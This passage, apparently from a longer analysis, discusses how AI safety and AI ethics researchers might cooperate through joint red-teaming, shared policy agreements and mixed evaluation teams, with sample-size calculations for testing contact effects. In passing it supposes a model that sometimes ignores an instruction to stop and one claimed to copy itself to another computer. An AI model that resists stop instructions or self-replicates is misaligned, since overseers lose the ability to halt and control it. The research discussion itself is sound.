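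Graduates of a joint programme would probably think well of their classmates. It's less clear that they would think better of the other field, because the professionals on the two-year Birmingham course came to see one another as atypical of their professions. The graduates might form a third group that finds both fields a little narrow. That would still be useful, but the benefit to research would take most of a decade to appear.

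### Joint red-teaming and structured disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that safety and ethics researchers red-team systems together, attacking them to find faults before someone else does. Of all the proposals, this one fits contact theory best, because the researchers work together against the model and can see whether they have succeeded. A red team can also finish in a few weeks, and Mousa found tentative evidence in football leagues that early success helps.

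One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that red teams often describe successful attacks in too little detail for others to reproduce them or generalize from them. Ethics researchers trained in qualitative methods could write better accounts. The evidence suggests that members of a mixed red team would feel warmer toward each other, but that their views of the other field would change little, if at all. The team should also find a wider range of faults if the safety researchers don't choose all the targets.

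Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also propose debates and adversarial workshops, in which the two sides argue under agreed rules. They want a vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts of values, so that nobody mistakes politeness for consensus. The forecasting project suggests that participants would learn to describe each other's arguments but rarely change their minds. The workshops could make the two sides feel warmer or cooler toward each other. Americans who talked about what they liked in their own party felt less listened to, while Brazilians who discussed policy for half an hour became friendlier. The most useful result of a workshop would be a list of questions that an experiment could answer.

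### Agreement without shared reasons

People can support the same policy for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. Their standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted without settling why people have rights. Such agreements suit cases where a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent.

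One proposal addresses the division between people concerned with near-term and long-term effects of AI, which only roughly matches the division between ethics and safety. It suggests four areas for agreement: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and protection of citizens against hidden manipulation. On manipulation, for instance, two people can support the same transparency law, one because they object to companies exploiting personal data today and the other because they fear that a future government will use AI to fix its values in place forever.

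Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. Biologists agreed on standards for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975, and a community of technical and social scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and arguably lost influence. Three selected cases can't establish a rule, but the pause letter fits the pattern. Some of its critics might have signed a version that asked for audits and watermarks without mentioning powerful digital minds.

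Such an agreement is a weak form of contact because two organizations can sign the same statement without their members ever meeting. It should therefore hardly change relations between colleagues or views of the other field. It supplies a common goal and, if both sides can refuse to sign, a limited kind of equal status, but its main output is the policy itself.

Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has explored their limits. A hasty deal on one policy may also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas recommend tying each agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

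*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for a broader coalition, arguing that the harms both sides worry about have a common source. This proposal requires more agreement on theory than Stix and Maas's does, so it is harder to achieve among people who distrust each other's theories.

A mixed team could use the narrower method every week. If a model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, a safety researcher may see an early sign of lost control, while an ethics researcher may see a company selling a defective product. They can agree to delay the release without settling who is right.

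### One team under three arrangements

Suppose a company employs eight safety researchers and four ethics researchers. It wants to know whether users can trick a new model into helping with cyberattacks, and whether the model refuses harmless requests from some groups more often than from others. The company could put everyone in a shared office with separate projects, have the safety researchers do the work and the ethics researchers review it afterwards, or make all 12 jointly responsible for one evaluation. The predictions in the table are inferences, and the real results could easily differ.

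| Arrangement | Conditions supplied | Relations between colleagues | Views of the other field | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared office | Perhaps authority support | Slightly warmer, or unchanged | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged, with an occasional joint project |
| Ethics review of finished work | Authority support | Unchanged or worse | Unchanged or worse | Finds some faults, but late |
| Jointly owned evaluation | All four, if both groups must approve the design and the result | Strained at first, then warmer | Slightly better on average | Slower at first, with fewer gaps |

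The office has only 32 possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The Harvard estimate implies 0.04 extra joint projects among these pairs, so the company shouldn't plan its release around getting one.

Having ethics researchers review finished work creates a problem whether or not they can block a release. If they can only comment, they are in the same position as the followers in the Mexican experiment, whose partners could ignore them. If they can block the release, safety researchers will encounter them mainly as an obstacle, when changes take the most work. For example, the reviewers might notice that every test prompt is in standard American English. Someone could have fixed this in an afternoon during the first week. Now the team has to write new prompts and repeat the whole test, which gives each group another reason to think the other is unreasonable.

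Joint ownership needs a rule about decisions, because the safety researchers would win any vote that split by field, eight to four. Requiring the approval of both groups would solve this but occasionally cause deadlock. The ethics researchers would also have more contact with the other field, since 8 of an ethics researcher's 11 teammates (73%) would be safety researchers, while only 4 of a safety researcher's 11 teammates (36%) would be ethics researchers. The ethics researchers would therefore probably do more of the adapting, like the Muslim workers in Ghosh's bakery.

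Going by Lowe's averages, a reasonable guess is that members' opinions of their teammates would improve by about 0.2 SD and their opinions of the other field by less than 0.1 SD. Either effect could be negative. If the team worked 20% more slowly at first, as the bakery's mixed lines did, a 10-week evaluation would take 12.5 weeks.

### How large a test would have to be

An experiment could assign teams to the three arrangements at random and compare them. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. This requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate (1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). With *n* people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/*n*) in SD units. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives:

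*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.08 SD would take about 2,450 people per arm, so three arms would take 7,350 people, or more than 600 teams like the one above. These teams would include about 2,450 ethics researchers, which is about a third of the 7,264 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data whose papers matched only ethics keywords.

A trial with 174 people per arm would be large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, roughly the average that Clochard reports for all contact experiments. But publication bias probably inflates that average somewhat. If the true effect were 0.08 SD, a trial of that size would have only a 12% chance of detecting it, and researchers might wrongly conclude that contact doesn't work.

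Studying people in teams raises the required sample size because people with the same manager and deadline tend to give similar answers. If 5% of the variation in answers comes from differences between teams, and each team has 12 people, each arm needs 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55 times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.08 SD then requires about 3,800 people per arm, and detecting an effect of 0.3 SD requires about 270, or 23 teams. Surveying people before the teams start would reduce these numbers by about half if their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7.

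### What smaller studies could measure

A company with three or four teams can't learn much about its researchers' views of the other field, but it could detect a large change in their behaviour. Suppose 20% of researchers in separate teams ask someone from the other field for advice in a given month, and mixing raises this to 60%. About 20 people in mixed teams and 20 in separate teams would be enough to detect the change, before adjusting for the grouping of people into teams. The company should count only advice on matters outside the joint task, because the task forces people to talk.

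A trial of mixed teams could also test how well the researchers understand each other's views. At the start and again after six months, each researcher would write a short essay arguing for the other field's priorities, and judges from that field would try to tell these essays from ones by their own colleagues. If the judges did worse the second time, the researchers would have learned something about each other's views.

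To measure the effect on output, a company could randomise evaluations instead of people. A team that runs 20 small evaluations a year could randomly pick 10 to do jointly and send the other 10 for review at the end. Someone outside the team would plant a few errors in each, such as a mislabelled dataset, and count how many the team caught. This design compares the same people under both arrangements, so differences between teams matter less. It can't measure attitudes, though, because friendships formed in one evaluation carry over into the next.

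Conferences bring together enough researchers for larger experiments than companies can run. If the organizers of an event with 800 researchers assigned half of them to work on a short problem with someone from the other field, they could detect an effect as small as about 0.2 SD. That is still about two and a half times the average effect of contact, so failing to detect an effect would not show that contact had none.

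### Reasons to keep the fields apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems but warn that connecting the AI safety and AI ethics communities might be undesirable. Separate fields can pursue independent lines of inquiry, and a forced synthesis could dilute both. They also see some value in confrontation, which can expose whose evidence counts and who benefits from a particular definition of "real" safety.

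Two groups can catch more faults between them if their mistakes are independent. Suppose safety researchers and ethics researchers each miss 30% of a model's faults. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of faults are missed by both. After a year on a mixed team, they may share assumptions, so that half of the faults one group misses are also missed by the other. Then 15% would be missed by both. But each group may also have learned what the other looks for. If this cut each group's misses to 20%, with the same overlap, 10% would be missed by both, which is almost the same as the original 9%.

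Friendship might also soften criticism. Reimer and Sengupta found that members of disadvantaged groups who had more contact perceived slightly less injustice, though for each of their three outcomes at least a quarter of the studies found the opposite. An ethics researcher who has lunch with the safety team every day may hesitate to publish a paper that embarrasses the team, and the employer may hesitate to allow its publication.

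Bo and colleagues warn that unifying the two fields from above could lead to "epistemic collapse" and academic gatekeeping. A conference that required authors from both fields would turn away good work by a lone philosopher or a team of engineers. One of the study's interviewees wanted the fields to engage with each other but didn't expect them to "flatten their differences completely".

Some ethics scholars reject the idea of two sides that should be reconciled. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, titled a July 2023 post "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism divides a group that was once united, and the title suggests that these groups never were. Bristow and colleagues cite the post for the claims that fears about AI alignment are rooted in eugenics and that alignment work has no value. More recently, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that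 people who promote AI and people who predict doom from it are flip sides of the same coin. On this view, a mixed team would bring together critics of the industry and people who help advertise its products, perhaps unintentionally.

### Replies

Bristow and colleagues believe that opponents of bridging are a minority and that many researchers would support joint work in return for reasonable concessions. For example, some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Bristow and colleagues give no count and withheld their references to the opponents, so readers can't check how small the minority is.

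Even if Bender's view is rare, contact is the wrong response to it, because it is a considered judgement rather than a prejudice. A company should therefore let people decline to join a mixed team without counting it against them. But Bender mainly objects to lending safety research credibility, which a joint evaluation doesn't have to do. If a safety researcher claims that a model can copy itself to another computer, a colleague who suspects hype is a good person to help design the test. Bristow and colleagues likewise recommend testing contested claims wherever possible.

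The argument from independence also depends on separate fields criticising each other, but fewer than 1% of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified confront the other field's position. Mixing a few teams would therefore put little existing criticism at risk.

A mixed team doesn't require the fields to merge. Stix and Maas say they are not proposing a merger, and they consider diversity good for a science. If four ethics researchers join a company's team, thousands of others can still criticise the company. Independent criticism would be at greater risk if a few rich companies hired most of the leading critics, so it matters who funds ethics research outside industry.

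Members of a mixed team might also help their own fields accept outside criticism. Bristow and colleagues encourage people to act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. A safety researcher who defends a bias audit to other safety researchers may persuade people who would ignore an ethics researcher. But someone who does this too often may stop seeming like a typical safety researcher and lose that influence.

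Bristow and colleagues also suggest an approach that doesn't require mixed teams. Different departments would take responsibility for different concerns, so an organization could cover both safety and ethics without making everyone agree on priorities. A company could combine this with joint ownership. The 12 researchers would produce the evaluation together, and a university ethics researcher would review the plan before work began and the results before release. To remain independent, the reviewer would need the right to publish the review and a contract that the safety department couldn't cancel.
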